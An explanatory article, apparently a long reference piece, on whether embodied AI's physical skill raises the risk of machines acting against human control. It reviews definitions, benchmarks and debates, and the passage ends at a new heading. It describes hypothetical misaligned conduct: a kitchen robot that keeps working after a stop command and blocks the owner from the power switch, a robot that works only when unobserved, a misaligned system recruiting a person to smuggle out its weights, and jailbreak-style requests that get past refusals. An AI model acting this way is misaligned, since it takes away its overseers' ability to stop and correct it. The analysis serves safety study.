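# Does skill at physical tasks make AI systems more likely to act against human control?

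## What does acting against human control mean, and where do physical skills come in?

An embodied system is an AI system that senses the physical world and acts on it through motors, such as a robot, drone or self-driving car. Developers increasingly run these machines with robot foundation models, large models that learn from varied data to control robots across many tasks. The machines are learning to cook, tidy, carry and use tools. They are worth buying because of their physical task skill, meaning the ability to move, handle objects and use tools well enough to finish a job. This skill has also led to debate over whether machines that are good at physical work are more likely to act against the people responsible for them, or would do more harm if they did.

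The field has no agreed name yet. *Physical AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, lists "embodied AI" and "physical AI" among the labels that companies use. The definition from Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who founded the robot-safety laboratory Convergent Robotics, requires at least one physical actuator (a motor or other moving part) and some autonomy. It excludes AI that acts only by getting people to do things. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From bits to atoms* that robotics also includes preprogrammed and remotely driven machines, whereas embodied AI learns to perceive, reason and act in a continuous loop with its surroundings. A self-driving taxi therefore counts as embodied AI, but a factory arm that repeats one welding path does not.

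### One robot, four kinds of harm

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) uses the running example of a robot that cooks and cleans in a family home. Such a robot could hurt someone in four different ways.

If the robot drops a pan of hot oil because its gripper slipped, that is an accident. Accidents can happen even when every movement goes to plan. Sinha and colleagues also worry about a robot that mixes bleach with ammonia while cleaning, or hands an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. In those cases, the harm comes from what the system failed to understand.

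If an owner orders a robot to assault a visitor and the robot obeys, that is misuse. Manufacturers can train a robot to refuse, but Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embodied AI* that a cleverly worded request can get past the refusal, a weakness robots inherit from the language models inside them.

An intruder might instead hijack the robot by breaking into its software and controlling it remotely. Activant Capital, an investment firm, describes a case in which strangers took control of home robots, drove them around the owners' houses, chased the pets and shouted profanities through the speakers until the owners shut the robots down.

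In the remaining case, the robot is scrubbing a worktop when its owner tells it to stop. It carries on, turning its body so that the owner cannot reach the power switch. This is acting against human control, which means pursuing a course that the responsible people have tried to stop, or would stop if they knew of it, by resisting or evading their intervention. The definition also covers concealment. A robot that scrubs only when the room is empty, because people interrupt it, has evaded intervention even though nobody ever told it to stop. A robot that refuses to hit the visitor has not acted against control in this sense, because it is not pursuing anything that a responsible person would want to stop.

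The debate about physical skill and control is about this kind of case, but accidents, misuse and hijacking often get mixed in, partly because all four can look the same to an observer. A robot that keeps scrubbing after someone shouts "stop" may have a dead microphone, an intruder at the controls, or orders from another family member to ignore the first. Feng and colleagues describe a version of this problem in engineering. Engineers traditionally use "safety" for random faults and "security" for deliberate attacks, but a laser pulse aimed at a robot's sensor and an unlucky reflection can cause the same failure of perception, and then the same collision. To show that a robot acted against control, an investigator would have to establish that the command reached the system, that it came from someone entitled to give it, and that nobody else was giving orders. The evidence would be stronger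 if the robot also changed its behavior to get around each new attempt to intervene.

Researchers also define key terms differently. Sinha and colleagues use "misalignment" for robot behavior that violates people's values even though the user meant well, which includes both seeking power and crushing a bag of chips by gripping it too hard. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, use the word only for cases in which the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, so the crushed chips would probably count as a mistake. "Loss of control" also lacks a settled meaning. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the AI testing organization Apollo Research, allow that it could start with a malfunction alone, without a misaligned goal.

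Some incidents will also have more than one cause. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

The kinds are still worth distinguishing because a remedy for one can make another worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) is about this tradeoff: an AI system that follows its users more faithfully is less likely to act against their wishes, but more useful to a user who means harm. A kitchen robot that always obeys its owner will stop scrubbing when told to, but it will also hit a visitor if the owner orders it to.

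### Motive, capacity and access

A robot acts against human control only when several conditions hold at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, sets out three conditions for a much more severe outcome, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The systems would need sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gave them the opportunity. The same conditions, which can be shortened to capacity, motive and access, apply to smaller incidents.

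A motive is a goal that human intervention would interfere with. A designer or user may have given the system that goal, or the system may have adopted it as a step toward another goal. The term doesn't imply feelings or consciousness. If training has left the robot with the goal of a clean worktop, and a stop command would prevent it from reaching that goal, the robot has a motive. It may still stop, because a system can have a motive to resist human control without attempting to do so.

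Capacity is what a system is able to do if it tries, which includes physical skill and much else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven abilities relevant to loss of control: carrying out plans autonomously, deceiving people, inferring what they believe, using information about its own situation, evading oversight, persuading people, and making or maintaining copies of itself. Dexterity is not on the list, though the list is not exhaustive. A robot could fold shirts perfectly and have almost none of these seven abilities.

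Stix and colleagues divide access into deployment context (where people have placed a system), affordances (the resources and opportunities within its reach) and permissions (what people allow it to do). For the kitchen robot, the context might be a home with small children. The affordances would include the stove, the knives and the wireless network, and the permissions might let the robot boil water unattended but not unlock the front door. Limits on access, such as a locked knife drawer, work whatever the robot's goals are. Stix and colleagues concentrate on access because researchers still understand little about how capabilities and propensities contribute to loss of control.

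### Multiplying the parts

Writers on AI risk have often broken a large claim into smaller ones and put a probability on each. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the argument that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, and arrived at an overall estimate of about 5 percent. The method also works for one robot in one kitchen. The chance that it acts against control and succeeds, over a year of service, is

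P(motive) × P(attempt given motive) × P(success given attempt)

where success means only that the robot completes the course its owner tried to stop. Capacity and access enter mainly through the last factor. The numbers below are invented, and serve only to show how the parts interact.

| Case | P(motive) | P(attempt given motive) | P(success given attempt) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
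| New skill doubles the chance of success | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Same skill, but no motive | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Same skill, and attempts become more common | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| Same skill, but its training halves the chance of a motive | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

Doubling the chance of success doubles the product, from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, but has no effect if the motive is absent. A demonstration that a robot has become more dexterous is therefore evidence about only one factor, and how worrying it is depends on the other two.

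The other factors may also change as skill increases. A system that can predict the results of its own actions might attempt more when it is more likely to succeed, in which case the added skill more than doubles the risk. Alternatively, the training that produced the skill may also have taught the robot to yield when people intervene, in which case the robot gains skill without any loss of human control. Anyone who argues that skill makes a system more dangerous, or safer, is assuming something about how skill affects these other factors, often without saying so.

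The product also leaves out severity. It could be the same for a robot vacuum that avoids being switched off for a minute and a cooking robot that does so while holding hot oil. Stix and colleagues grade loss of control by how badly it affects people and how hard it is to interrupt. Their scale runs from "deviation", which causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain, to a strict form that includes human extinction. A single kitchen robot that resists being switched off is at the bottom of that scale, and a small chance of an outcome near the top could matter far more than a large chance of minor damage.

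### Three ways a physical skill could matter

Most obviously, physical skills give an AI system more ways to act against human control. A robot hand that can chop vegetables can also hold a door shut or pull out a network cable. Sinha and colleagues argue that embodied systems, unlike AI without a body, can accumulate material resources and alter their physical surroundings to reduce human oversight. These abilities make an attempt more likely to succeed, but they do not give the system a reason to try.

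Training could supply one, because the process that produces a skill also shapes goals, sometimes badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The agent could still navigate, but it had learned to pursue the wrong thing. A cleaning robot that was rewarded for finished worktops, and never interrupted during training, might likewise learn to finish worktops but learn nothing about stopping. It might then work around an interruption or merely fail to respond, and only working around it would be acting against control. Training could also make a robot more likely to accept control, since developers could include thousands of interruptions and reward the robot for yielding to them.

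The third route is that people may give a skilled robot more access. They wouldn't trust a robot that breaks plates with the stove or a key to the house, but they might after it has cooked well for a few months. Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic pressure to put more capable AI systems into higher-stakes settings, with broader permissions and more ways to act. Alt and colleagues add that deployment itself makes intervention harder, because shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet of robots may require physical work across many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A robot's access can grow even if the robot itself doesn't change. A goal that caused no trouble in a test kitchen, where an engineer could switch the robot off, could cause some in a house whose owner is at work.

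### An old fear and two current claims

The fear that skilled servants will turn on their masters is at least as old as the word "robot", which comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*. The play centers on a factory that makes artificial people for labor. One of them, Radius, tells the factory manager's wife that humans are not as strong or as skillful as the robots and do nothing but give orders. He then says, "I want to be master over people." According to the MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*, Radius goes on to lead the revolution that removes humans from power.

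The revolt in Čapek's play depends on more than the robots' skill, because human decisions also gave them motive and access. A scientist at the factory had given Radius a better brain than the other robots and had been making the newer models more like human beings. People had also given robots firearms to put down rebellious workers, and governments had turned them into soldiers. According to Seton Hill University's page on *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, Čapek objected to the attention that critics gave the machines and said he was "much more interested in men than in Robots."

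The modern argument for concern is that physical skill makes a loss of human control more likely, because people will trust a capable machine with more and find it harder to stop. It would also make the loss more harmful, because the machine can act on the world directly. Critics respond that skill at a task such as folding laundry doesn't show that a machine wants to dominate people or is able to, and that those who see a threat in it are attributing intentions to a machine.

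In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research organization RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) argue that losing control of an AI agent would have worse consequences if it had a body, and that more capable robots would make any hostile use of them more serious. Their scenarios mostly assume a motive, whether a criminal's, an enemy state's or a misaligned AI's, so they bear far more on severity and the chance of success than on whether a robot would resist human control. Vermeer and colleagues also expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings.

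Joe Jones, a co-inventor of the Roomba robot vacuum, takes the other side in Nautilus' *Don't Fear the Robot*. The core of the first Roomba's program made it drive forward and turn away after a bump, but people who watched it told Jones about the elaborate plans they thought it was making. Jones also argues that a robot that sells carries only the parts and code its task requires, because anything more adds to the cost, so it has no spare computing power for plotting world domination. This argument is persuasive about a Roomba but much less so about a robot foundation model, which developers build to handle many tasks, including ones that nobody specified in advance.

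## Does skill at one household task show wider ability?

The first Roomba, which went on sale in September 2002, could clean a floor but could not tell where it was. Joe Jones explains in Nautilus that a position-sensing system would have added more than $1,000 to the cost, so the designers had the robot wander, which covers the room given enough time. The core of its program consists of two behaviors, Cruise and Escape. Cruise uses no sensors and constantly signals the motors to drive forward. Escape monitors two switches on the front bumper and spins the robot away from the side that was hit, or in an arbitrary direction if both switches close at once. When Cruise and Escape send commands at the same time, Escape takes priority.

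In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose former company iRobot makes the Roomba, described a later Roomba with more sensors. It slowed down near obstacles, avoided falling down stairs, and circled over a dirty patch until its acoustic sensors no longer picked up the rattle of debris. Yet Brooks pointed out that it did not know humans existed. It treated a person in its path like any other obstacle, had no representation of a house, and did not connect the dirt with the people who lived there. Baxter, a factory robot from Brooks's next company, was more aware of people and stopped when it bumped into one, but it could not connect the person in its way with the person who had trained it.

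A robot can clean well and still lack almost all the abilities it would need to act against human control. To evade its owner, for example, it would first need to distinguish its owner from the furniture.

### Performance and competence

Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, argues that people cannot judge a machine's abilities from small samples the way they usually can judge another person's. Someone who can make a bed in a strange house can almost certainly find the front door, follow a spoken request and notice a child on the stairs. Performance is success at a particular task, and competence is the wider understanding that a person who succeeded at it would have. Chess programs outperform every human player, but the ones Brooks had in mind could not explain why a type of move is good, and people could learn from them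 only by playing against them. An image-labeling program of the time could correctly label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy, but it could not have indicated where a robot should reach to pick the baby up.

Brooks later turned the point into a law in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*. When an AI system performs a task, he writes, people immediately estimate its competence in related areas, and their estimate is usually far too high. Roboticists make the same mistake. In Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026), Karol Hausman, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, includes himself among the people who judge robots badly. He says robots can do acrobatics that few humans could manage, but picking up a Coke can is very difficult for them.

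If performance doesn't reveal competence, then watching a robot do one household job well won't show whether it has wider abilities. Some people take this distinction to mean that the robot has only that one skill, but that conclusion needs another premise. Jones supplies one by arguing from cost that anything a task doesn't require, even surplus intelligence, makes a robot harder to sell.

Jones is still right about most robots now at work. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, writes that most follow preprogrammed routines or have a person operating them remotely, and that their tasks are narrow and repetitive. Parada leads robotics at Google DeepMind, which sells an alternative and so has a reason to stress the limits of older machines, but the research organization Epoch AI also says that the large majority of deployed industrial robots are scripted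 or remotely operated. The argument from cost is weaker for newer kinds of robots.

### How developers join broad knowledge to a robot

In 2014, Brooks discussed giving a Roomba or a Baxter an understanding of the world like that of Watson, IBM's question-answering system. He wrote that "no one is really trying" because the technical difficulties were enormous and the benefits unknown.

In April 2022, Google researchers released SayCan, in which a large language model broke a request such as cleaning up a spill into steps for a robot, beginning with fetching a rag. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, the language model's broad knowledge, such as that a placemat makes a poor rag, improved the robot's choices. Parada's *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world* explains that Google DeepMind went further in 2025 with a model that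 controls robots directly and is based on its general-purpose model Gemini 2.0. Epoch AI reports that the humanoid maker Figure has also connected its robots to OpenAI's models to help them work out what a task requires.

A common design for robot foundation models is the vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Physical Intelligence built a recent one from Gemma 3, a vision-language model that Google had already trained on images and text. Gemma 3 has about 4 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This "backbone" could already connect the word "fridge" with a picture of a fridge, but it had never controlled a robot.

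Developers typically train a model on recordings of a robot doing the same task hundreds of times while someone operates it remotely, as a roboticist explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Each recording pairs the camera images and the robot's joint positions with the motor commands that followed. Physical Intelligence also used videos of people doing tasks, attempts by its earlier models, and failures.

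Ai and colleagues then attached an "action expert", a smaller network of 860 million parameters that takes the backbone's internal activity as input and outputs a short sequence of motor commands. The robot usually carries out only the first part of the sequence before the model takes in new images and computes another.

Training makes the recorded movements as probable as possible, given what the robot's sensors registered and what it was supposed to do. In symbols, it maximizes the average over all the recordings of

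log π(a<sub>t:t+H</sub> | o<sub>t−T:t</sub>, C<sub>t</sub>)

where π is the model, a the actions from time t to H steps later, o the observations over the last T steps, and C the context, such as the instruction "clean up the kitchen". (The action expert works with an approximation to this quantity.) The formula contains no term for a clean kitchen. It scores how closely the model's movements match the recorded ones.

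In earlier models from Physical Intelligence, the context was a short description of the task. For π0.7, Ai and colleagues added labels for the speed of each attempt, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. At run time the operators ask for high quality and no mistakes, so the model can learn from botched attempts without imitating them. The context can also include an image, generated by a separate model, of what the scene should look like a few moments later.

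The robot can benefit from the backbone's general knowledge only if some of it survives training. Ai and colleagues use a technique called knowledge insulation, which stops the action expert's training signal from flowing back into the backbone, and they train the backbone on robot data by a more stable method.

As a test, Physical Intelligence asked a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. Its announcement of *π0.7* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) reports that the robot made a few false starts and did part of the job. The robot did much better when a person talked it through the steps. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports a success rate of 5 percent without instructions and 95 percent with human guidance. After a long search through the training data, the company found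 two episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, and some footage from DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. It concluded that the model had probably combined such fragments with knowledge from the web.

The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* questions how new the task was. In the DROID footage, a robot arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a sweet potato. Physical Intelligence concedes that there is too much training data for anyone to be sure which tasks are new. The model may have relied more on recalling what it saw in training than on combining it in new ways. Even so, a spoken sentence about an appliance changed what this robot did, while no sentence would have affected Cruise and Escape.

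### How far the skills carry over

An unfamiliar home is a good test of transfer because the furniture, lighting and clutter are all different. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 can follow open-ended instructions in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. Figure has published success rates for a similar test of its Helix 2.5 model. Its humanoids had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes where they had never trained, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that they succeeded in 56 percent of trials. An otherwise identical model that had not first learned from Figure's large dataset of human behavior succeeded in 9 percent.

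That comparison weakens the argument from cost. By Jones's standard, a large collection of human behavior is superfluous to folding a towel, but robots without it mostly failed in strangers' homes. Breadth is now part of what the task requires, and developers can spread its cost over many products. Physical Intelligence says that a general model greatly reduces the data and effort needed for each new task or robot. Since October 2026, it has let other companies adapt its latest models to their own machines (Physical Intelligence, *Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026).

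A 56 percent success rate at three kinds of chore is still far from general household ability, and Figure had trained its robots on those chores in other places. ZDNet Korea's *똑똑한 휴머노이드 로봇, 가사노동은 초보* (2026) cites a broader measure from Stanford University's AI Index, in which robots safely completed only about 12 percent of tasks in real homes, compared with 89.4 percent in software simulations. Slippery floors, stuck drawers and scattered toys account for some of the difference. The company 1X, which is taking orders for its home robot NEO, offers owners remote help from a human expert for tasks the robot can't yet do alone.

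Skills also transfer between tools. Li Yuan (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, describes a demonstration by the robotics company Generalist, whose researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. When they swapped the brush for a banana, the robot laid the banana flat against the table and swept with it. When they gave it a dustpan, it stopped sweeping, pushed the blocks onto the pan with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. Nobody had taught it to use a banana or a dustpan for this task. The same model, GEN-1.5, can attempt a new task after a single demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, without further training. Generalist compares this to reminding the model of something it can almost do already, which is probably right, because a few seconds of video can't teach a robot how to grasp.

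π0.7 also transferred a skill from one robot to another. Physical Intelligence had recorded laundry folding on a small two-armed robot, then had the model fold shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which it had no folding data. The Decoder reports an 80 percent success rate, which matched that of human operators who averaged 375 hours of remote-control experience but were trying the task on those arms for the first time.

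Success rates are higher in factories because the work varies less. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid running its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model had worked on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany with a success rate of 96 percent. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), the robot moved metal brackets from bins to trays in the order each vehicle required, after the model had a few weeks of additional training. The 96 percent therefore applies to one well-practiced skill. Google DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 laboratory tasks, such as serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette, and reported success rates 30 to 100 percent higher than the previous version's, depending on the task.

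Parada says that developers have to choose between maximum accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many things, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. If so, the robot that performs a task best may be the one with the narrowest training, whereas an observer would expect a person who performed it that well to have wider ability.

These limits may not last. The roboticist in the Scientific American interview designed a set of household challenges for humanoids and expected that spreading peanut butter and inserting a key would require a sense of force. Robots completed the challenges within months, and Physical Intelligence's robots did those two tasks using only cameras, after training on more demonstrations.

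### General-purpose models at the controls

Researchers have also used general-purpose language models to control robots, including models that nobody trained for robotics. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published one such test in November 2026, using a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands and a camera on its head. Nine models directed it by writing code, while separate software kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks, followed by scored attempts in rooms with different layouts and lighting. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, completing 61 of its 100 attempts.

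A score like this is only a rough estimate of a robot's true success rate. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates that if a robot succeeds in 90 percent of 70 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be between 80.5 and 95.9 percent. For 61 successes in 100 attempts, the same method gives a range of roughly 51 to 71 percent, assuming the attempts were all alike.

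Results varied between tasks, and the differences are more informative than the average. GPT-6.2 Astra got full marks for playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor, and all nine models steered the robot perfectly through a warehouse. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the nine models together put five dishes in the rack. The models had the most trouble with grasping. Whenever a model moved a box onto a shelf, it pressed the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers.

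Longer jobs are harder still. *Robots' Last Exam*, another test from November 2026, uses 16 complete workflows, such as preparing a drink in a café, where one early mistake can make the remaining steps impossible. When nine models controlled free-floating grippers in simulation, the best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, finished five workflows. None finished any when controlling a simulated robot body with mechanical limits. Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80 separate short tasks in which the starting position was already prepared, according to Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*.

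The earlier GPT-6 Astra briefly had the highest average on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, ahead of specialized robot models. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* explains that it did very well on tasks that needed knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise ones, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The best specialized models did well on the precise tasks and struggled with those that needed knowledge, so a few more precision tasks could have changed the ranking. These results suggest that Brooks was about half right when he said that "language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way", as quoted in Samuel Greengard's *Can LLMs Make Robots Smarter?*.

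Anthropic's experiments with a robot dog show how quickly the part of robotics that depends on knowledge has advanced. In August 2025, the company randomly divided eight of its staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked them to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The teams had to connect their computers to the robot, read data from its camera and its lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance), write a program to steer it, and get it to find and return the ball by itself. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks that both teams finished. Its largest advantage was in connecting to the hardware, where the other team believed incorrect information online and gave up on the easiest method. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

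Two teams of four are a very small sample, and the participants used Claude every day at work, so doing without it may have slowed the other team more than it would have slowed outsiders. The sequel, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), gave most of the same tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, which worked alone except that a researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt and approved commands.

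| Who did the work | Time for the four tasks that all completed | Lines of code written |
|---|---|---|
| Four people without Claude | 361 minutes | 1,136 |
| Four people with Claude | 181 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock it toward the starting point, but it controlled the movement poorly. People with a handheld controller had managed this by watching where the ball rolled and correcting each push. Ilie and colleagues add that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve Claude at robotics, and that the gains came from general scaling. This may be the most telling result of the two experiments about what a skill reveals, because the model became far better at operating an unfamiliar machine without anyone setting out to teach it that.

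How well a general model performs also depends on how it is connected to the robot. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had language models control a simulated arm in kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. When the models chose each small movement themselves, they completed between 0 and 5.5 percent of the tasks. Success rose substantially when a vision-language-action model proposed the movements and the language model accepted, changed or replaced them.

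On familiar tasks, every pairing of a supervising language model with the vision-language-action model did worse than the vision-language-action model alone, because the language models overrode good proposals. But on three new tasks that the vision-language-action model could never complete by itself, Claude Mythos Preview solved a significant portion by correcting it. Berman and colleagues conclude that testing a model on its own will understate what it can do once it is part of a robot.

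### What a household skill is evidence of

If a robot folds towels every day in the same laundry room, its skill is very weak evidence of wider ability. A few hundred demonstrations and a narrow program might be enough, and the robot could exactly fit Jones's description of a machine with nothing to spare. The evidence is stronger if the robot folds a stranger's towels in a house it has never entered. Judging by Figure's 9 percent, robots seldom manage this without broad prior training, so an observer can reasonably infer that the skill comes from a broad model.

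Someone who sees a robot fold towels can't infer that it has the other abilities of a person who folds towels. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 can fold laundry and operate an espresso machine, but according to Exame it can't make toast from start to finish on a single command, so someone has to give it the steps. A robot running only this model is unlikely to be able to carry out a long plan to avoid being switched off.

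Clumsiness doesn't show that a robot's model is weak, either. Kiến Thức notes that the models that failed to load a washing machine can write software, analyze data and solve mathematical problems. In 2014, Brooks expected that a direct understanding of the world and dexterous hands would both most likely take centuries, but in these models knowledge has come well ahead of dexterity. A home robot that drops plates may have more of the planning ability relevant to loss of control than a machine that never drops anything, if a leading language model plans its work.

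The models a robot uses, and what each one decides, are a better guide to its wider ability than its skill at folding. In Google DeepMind's system, Gemini Robotics 2.5 produces the movements while the general-purpose Gemini 4 Argon supervises the robot's decisions, Infobae reports. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, according to UA.News, so the robot's onboard computing power no longer limits how capable the models directing it can be. Jones could be sure what a Roomba contained because its whole program was on board when it left the factory. A cloud-connected robot could get a much more capable planner overnight without its owner noticing any change in how it folds towels.

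General AI may come to control even robots that have simple programs of their own. *Robot-Use Agents*, a post on the website of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggests that AI agents may soon be able to operate any physical robot, and perhaps any device connected to the internet, just as they can already operate any digital tool. Slow responses and doubtful reliability are still obstacles, though the post's author expects both to be overcome. An agent that took over a robot vacuum this way would bring knowledge of people and houses that the vacuum lacks, but it could still act only through the vacuum's wheels and brush.

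## Does competence bring a wish to dominate?

A robot controlled by a broad model is more capable of acting against human control than a Roomba is. Whether it has a motive to do so is a separate question, and several prominent scientists think people who fear capable machines have confused capability with motive.

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, set out this view in 2019 in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. Their argument has four premises:

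1. Intelligence is an ability to gain knowledge and skills and use them to reach a goal. The goal itself comes from somewhere else.
2. The drive to dominate comes from natural selection, which favored it in some species because it helped individuals to reproduce.
3. AI systems did not evolve, so they do not have this drive.
4. People choose the goals of AI systems.

If all four are true, an AI system will not try to dominate people unless someone gives it that goal, however intelligent it becomes. Zador and LeCun define intelligence broadly enough to include skills, so their argument also covers a robot that gets better at chopping vegetables.

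### Elephants, orangutans and loyal staff

Zador and LeCun argue that people mistakenly expect intelligence and dominance to go together because, among our often violent primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals gain rank and have more offspring. The two might not go together in a species with a different history. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the females do not seek dominance, though males sometimes fight over them. The sexes differ in how hard they compete but presumably not much in intelligence, and Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence.

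These examples are good evidence that intelligence does not automatically produce a drive to dominate. Elephants and orangutans are also strong and good at handling objects, so the same goes for physical skill. But the examples concern only the desire for dominance. An elephant with no interest in rank will still break a fence to reach a field of maize, and a machine with no wish to dominate people could likewise resist those who try to stop it. LeCun and other researchers debated this point online in 2019.

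In a passage quoted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), the psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar objection, accusing people who predict disaster of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He asks why superhumanly intelligent robots would want to take over the world, since "being smart is not the same as wanting something". The charge fits Čapek's Radius, who has the ambitions of a human rebel. It is a weaker reply to people who have other reasons for concern, because explaining where a fear came from does not show whether it is justified.

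LeCun later compared AI systems to clever subordinates. Futurism quotes him as saying that political, business and military leaders often have advisers smarter than themselves, and that most people have no trouble leading such a group. The Decoder's *'Apex species'* reports his conclusion: "We will design AI to be like the supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member."

This comparison assumes more than the 2019 essay did. A machine with no drive to dominate might still be indifferent to its owner's instructions, whereas a loyal employee wants to carry them out, or at least accepts the boss's decision. Employers also get loyalty partly through hiring, pay and the power to dismiss. LeCun expects designers to build the right drives into AI, so his conclusion depends on how well they can do that. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent a common method of training chatbots, is much less confident.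 He told reporters in the fall of 2026 that "we are not very good at directing the AI systems we create", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*.

### What the orthogonality thesis does and doesn't rule out

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the separation of intelligence from goals precisely in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" can be paired, at least in theory, with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to reach an end, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake.

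The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complex goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The first Roomba is an example of the first exception, since its Cruise and Escape behaviors have nowhere to store a goal about people.

Bostrom agrees with Pinker that people read human drives into machines. He borrows an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Old science fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress, although an alien would have no reason to find her attractive. An AI system need not care about its reputation or resent anyone, but it also need not care about people. Bostrom's examples of possible final goals include counting the grains of sand on an island and making as many paperclips as possible.

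The thesis therefore supports the critics, but it also limits what they can conclude. A robot's skill with a knife shows neither that it wants to hurt anyone nor that it would avoid doing so. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, made the second point in Toronto in November 2026. He said the central difficulty is that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things, as Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*. Pinker used a similar idea to reassure people that intelligence doesn't bring hostile goals, while Hinton was warning that it doesn't bring helpful ones either.

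The thesis is also only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the debate slides from this claim to a much stronger one about how likely hostile AI is. In the earlier calculation for a kitchen robot, the thesis leaves P(motive) almost entirely open. It doesn't follow that a skilled robot must have a motive or that an intelligent one must lack it. Bostrom adds that a possible combination of intelligence and goals may still be hard to build, and that a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to give a machine than a humanlike set of values. If so, LeCun's loyal staff member would be one of the harder systems to design.

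### Could a system reason its way to better goals?

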